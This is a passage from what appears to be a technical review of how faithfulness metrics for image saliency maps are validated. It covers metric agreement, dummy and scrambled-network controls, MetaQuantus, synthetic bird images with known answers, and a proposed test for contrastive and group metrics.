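The third check was whether different faithfulness metrics agree. The correlation between the one-pixel metric and AOPC was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the saliency method. The two versions of AOPC reversed the order of the methods. SHAP and gradient times input did best when the most salient pixels were replaced first, but the edge detector did best when the least salient were replaced first. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of a single colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information.

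A metric can rank methods reliably on average even when its rankings agree little from image to image. Suppose one method beats another on 55% of photographs. Alpha would be only about 0.01, yet over 10,000 photographs the better method would almost certainly win more often. A low alpha therefore matters most to someone who must rely on a single map, such as a clinician with one scan. Elisha and colleagues report only averages, so their stable rankings don't show which method would be best for a particular photograph.

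*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from the study by Tomsett and colleagues that researchers should use several metrics and report where the metrics disagree. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) advises against using faithfulness as the only criterion, because faithfulness metrics can be unreliable. This advice is sensible, but Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and presented their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding.

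### The same checks on ImageNet

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, repeated the first two checks with larger networks and photographs. Their metrics use mosaics, two-by-two grids of photographs. Two of the photographs show the target class and two show something else, so a map of the target class should mark the target's photographs. Precision is the share of all positive saliency that falls on those two photographs. Sensitivity is the share of the saliency on those two photographs that is positive rather than negative.

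For precision, with eight saliency methods, alpha was:

| Mosaics | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Precision ranked the methods fairly consistently for cats and cars, at least on ResNet50, but not for two similar breeds, the kind of classes that contrastive metrics must handle. This is not surprising, because a faithful map of one breed's logit should also mark the shared fur in the other breed's pictures, and precision would penalise this.

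Sensitivity requires negative scores, which only four of the methods produce. On the dog mosaics with ResNet50, alpha for these four was 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.24 for precision. Sensitivity seems much more reliable, probably mainly because some methods always produce fewer negative scores than others, which has little to do with telling the breeds apart. For example, B-cos, which uses a specially designed network, gives hardly any pixels a negative score, and a map without negative scores has perfect sensitivity no matter which pixels it marks.

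In the second check, the correlations between methods on the cat and car mosaics were mostly close to 0 and never above 0.54, but some on the dog mosaics were close to 1. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the methods "tend to work individually but some of them fail jointly". They also acknowledge that a method could get perfect scores by marking a single pixel.

### Maps that ought to fail

Tomsett and colleagues advised developers to look for ways to trick their own metrics. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues did this in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* with three dummy maps: random values, the output of an edge detector, and a bright blob in the centre of the picture. They used 14 metrics to compare the dummies with nine real saliency methods on 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

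None of the six metrics that measure faithfulness ranked all three dummies low for every network and image collection. With ResNet-50, pixel flipping (the deletion test) gave the random map a good rank. Another metric measures how steadily the class probability rises as pixels are added in order of importance. It ranked the central blob first or last, depending on the image collection.

Of the three dummies, the blob is the least convincing test of a metric, because it may deserve a good score. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central blob is a reasonable guess at where the evidence is. A random map has no such advantage, but it may still do well on pixel flipping because scattered black pixels disturb the network across the whole picture.

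Stassin and colleagues also varied the fill. For some pairs of fills, the correlation between the two rankings from pixel flipping was below 0.2. When the metric removed square patches instead of single pixels, the correlation stayed above 0.85 for every pair, which is a good argument for using patches. However, the patch version also ranked the random map highly with ResNet-50, so a metric can be stable across fills and still fail an easy test of validity.

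*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested even simpler dummy maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. One gave almost every pixel a value of 0.5. It scored about as well as real maps on average drop, but low on ROAD. In the average drop test, this map only darkens the picture evenly, so the classifier can presumably still recognise the object. The paper's version of ROAD subtracts the class probability after removing the most salient pixels from the probability after removing the least salient ones, so a map with no meaningful order should score near zero.

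### Scrambled networks as a control

Researchers can also make a map that should fail by damaging the network it comes from. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer after another, and compared the maps before and after. If a method's maps barely change, they can't depend much on what the network has learned. The test is a negative control, a case in which a real effect should disappear.

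The test can identify bad methods, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. Stassin and colleagues found that the edge detector and the central blob failed, as they should, but the random map did well because it changes every time. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, also report that several research groups found confounding factors in the test.

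Their own framework, MetaQuantus, applies a similar idea to metrics. It adds noise to the photograph or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, a metric's scores and its ranking of the saliency methods should stay about the same. If the noise is strong enough to change the prediction, the scores should change clearly, and they should fall. MetaQuantus rates each of these four results from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings.

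On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.70, and faithfulness correlation, which compares the saliency of sets of pixels with the effect of removing them, scored 0.48. After weak noise, the three saliency methods in the test kept their rank about 71% of the time under pixel flipping, but only about a third of the time under faithfulness correlation, as we would expect from random ranking.

None of the ten metrics in the test reached 1, but that standard may be too strict. MetaQuantus uses the p-value of a statistical test to check whether a metric's scores stay the same after weak noise. If two sets of scores differ only by chance, the p-value averages about 0.5. A metric that behaved perfectly in every other respect would then get about 0.88 instead of 1.

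A more serious problem is that a metric could do well on MetaQuantus without using the map at all. For example, a metric could return only the husky's lead over the malamute in the intact photograph. Weak noise would hardly change this lead, and strong noise would lower it because the classifier would no longer predict "husky". The metric would meet MetaQuantus's requirements even though it gives every map the same score. The published version of CCS includes this starting gap, so a good MetaQuantus result would be little evidence that CCS is valid. Hedström and colleagues accept that their framework tests reliability and that nobody can determine a metric's validity without known answers.

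A better control would compute the map from the scrambled network but score it on the intact one. Any drop in the score would then have to come from the map.

### Images with a known answer

Researchers can come closer to testing validity by building the images themselves. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help a network identify the shape. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, and the team treated the pixels of the shape as the true map. They then made maps with ten methods and checked which metrics gave better scores to maps closer to the true one. Average drop did worst, and the team's own metric, ARCC, did best. ARCC combines ROAD with measures of how compact a map is and how little it changes when the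 method runs again on the masked image.

This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, some of the shapes are deliberately very small, which gives metrics that reward compact maps an advantage that may be unrelated to faithfulness. Second, the images determine where the information is, but not which part of it a network uses. A network might tell a triangle from a circle by one corner, in which case a faithful map would mark only part of the shape.

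*FunnyBirds* (2023), the set of artificial birds used to test IIA, avoids the second problem by testing parts. Its 50,500 images show 50 species, and every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Researchers remove a part and compare the change in the network's output with that part's saliency, so they don't have to assume which parts the network uses. When Domeniconi and colleagues checked the metrics against FunnyBirds scores, ARCC was no longer clearly better than ROAD, so ARCC's earlier lead may have depended on the small shapes.

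Mosaics can also provide known answers. Fresz and colleagues describe a version by Rao and colleagues in which each picture has its own output layers, which receive no information from the other pictures, so any saliency on the other pictures must be a mistake. This tests whether a map finds the right picture, but not whether it finds the right part of the object in it. Ordinary mosaics are also unusual inputs for a classifier. For fewer than half of the cat and car mosaics, ResNet50's top prediction was one of the two classes shown.

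With natural photographs, we no longer know which features the classifier uses. It may rely on the background, as one classifier did when it recognised wolves by the snow. Real breeds also differ in many ways at once, and a classifier might use any combination of these differences.

A metric that works on simple images may also fail on complex ones. Tomsett and colleagues tried to generate images with known answers, but could do so only for very simple models. They found the results of limited use because they differed from the results for more complex models and datasets. They mention this only in a footnote, without figures, but it is a reason to test metrics on both simple and complex images.

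### A validation for contrastive and group metrics

These checks could be combined into one test of contrastive and group metrics. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers come from the published formulas, not from an experiment.

The test would begin with artificial birds like those in FunnyBirds, with 15 species in three groups of five. The feet and the tail determine the group:

| Group | Feet | Tail |
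|---|---|---|
| 1 | Webbed | Long |
| 2 | Clawed | Long |
| 3 | Webbed | Short |

Within a group, the species differ only in their beaks, and the same five beaks occur in every group. Everything else varies at random. For a bird from group 1, the beak is the answer to "why this species and not the others in its group?". The feet are the answer to "why group 1 and not group 2?", and the feet and tail together are the answer to "why group 1?". We can check that the classifier has learned these rules by swapping one part at a time.

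Because we know the answers, we can test the metrics before involving any saliency method. We draw maps by hand that mark one part each, adding empty background so that they all cover the same area. Suppose that the classifier is certain of the species at first. When we hide a part, it divides the probability equally among the species that still fit. For a bird from group 1, with group 2 as the rival group, the scores would be:

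| Hidden part | This species | Rest of group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Feet | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tail | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wings | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beak, feet and tail | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

When parts are hidden one at a time, each metric scores the correct one highest. But on CGC, hiding all three parts scores as high as hiding only the beak, and on CGS it scores as high as hiding only the feet. If the first mask is large enough to cover all three parts, a map that marks them all could tie with the correct map. The first RFxG mask covers 10% of the picture, so the test should use smaller steps.

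Testing CCS requires a different bird because CCS hides the evidence for the rival class. The upper half of the bird's beak could come from one species and the lower half from another in the same group. If the classifier prefers the first species, hiding the lower half should widen that species' lead over the second.

The next step is to use real saliency methods. We use each method to make a map for every question, including the ordinary "why this species?", and score every map on every metric. The RFxG study does not include this comparison. On each metric, the map made for that metric's question should score best. For CCS, that is the map for the reverse question.

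Poolpol and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison with their averaged maps. For gradient rollout, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) rose from 0.336 with single-class maps to 0.409 with averaged maps. For GMAR, another method that combines attention with gradients, it barely changed (0.445 and 0.444). A metric can therefore seem unable to detect the wrong kind of map only because a method's maps hardly change with the question. Testing the metric on several methods would help to show whether the metric or the method is responsible.

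We would then repeat the comparison on photographs and add maps that ought to fail: random maps, edge maps, maps of the background, and maps from a scrambled network. To put the metrics on a common scale, we can express each score relative to a random map and the best possible map:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{S_{\text{map}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the map is no better than random, and 1 means it is as good as possible. This scaling removes the starting gap from CCS and the effect of group size from PGS. For the artificial birds, the best map is the one we drew by hand. For photographs, we would have to search for it by trying many combinations of patches, so $S_{\text{best}}$ would be an estimate. We should leave out photographs whose best map is hardly better than a random one, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

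The test should cover several CNNs, transformers and fills, and report how well the rankings agree, with confidence intervals from resampling the photographs. It should also compare more than five saliency methods. Five methods form only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent methods in a ranking lowers Kendall's rank correlation from 1 to 0.8. The 12 kinds of map in the study by Stassin and colleagues form 66 pairs.

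Ideally, the team running the test would have no method or metric of its own in the comparison, but this is rarer than it sounds. Two of Stassin's collaborators also developed Poly-CAM, one of the nine real methods in their study. Wojciech Samek, who worked on MetaQuantus, also helped introduce pixel flipping. These connections need not have affected the results, but a team could reduce any doubt by publishing its images, expected answers and pass marks before scoring anything.

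### Results that would count against a metric

The clearest failure would be if, on the artificial birds, a hand-drawn map of the correct part scored no better than a map of the wings or the background. This would show that the metric doesn't measure what it is meant to. Poor saliency methods couldn't explain the result, because the test doesn't use any.

If the hand-drawn maps pass but the matching maps from real methods don't score best, the result is harder to interpret because the methods may have marked the wrong parts. We could check this on the bird images. The result counts against the metric only if the methods' maps are right and still don't score best.

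On photographs, a metric fails if random maps, or maps from a scrambled network, regularly score as well as maps from the intact network. Maps from a scrambled network may still do better than random ones because they can follow the outline of the object. A ranking that changes with the fill is a less serious problem, but it means researchers must name the fill they used and limit their conclusions to it.

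For the RFxG metrics, the most important test is the comparison with ordinary maps, which answer questions like "why sports car?". Suppose these maps differ from the maps made for the question each metric tests, but score just as well on CGC, PGS and CGS. Then the metrics have failed, even if their rankings are stable.
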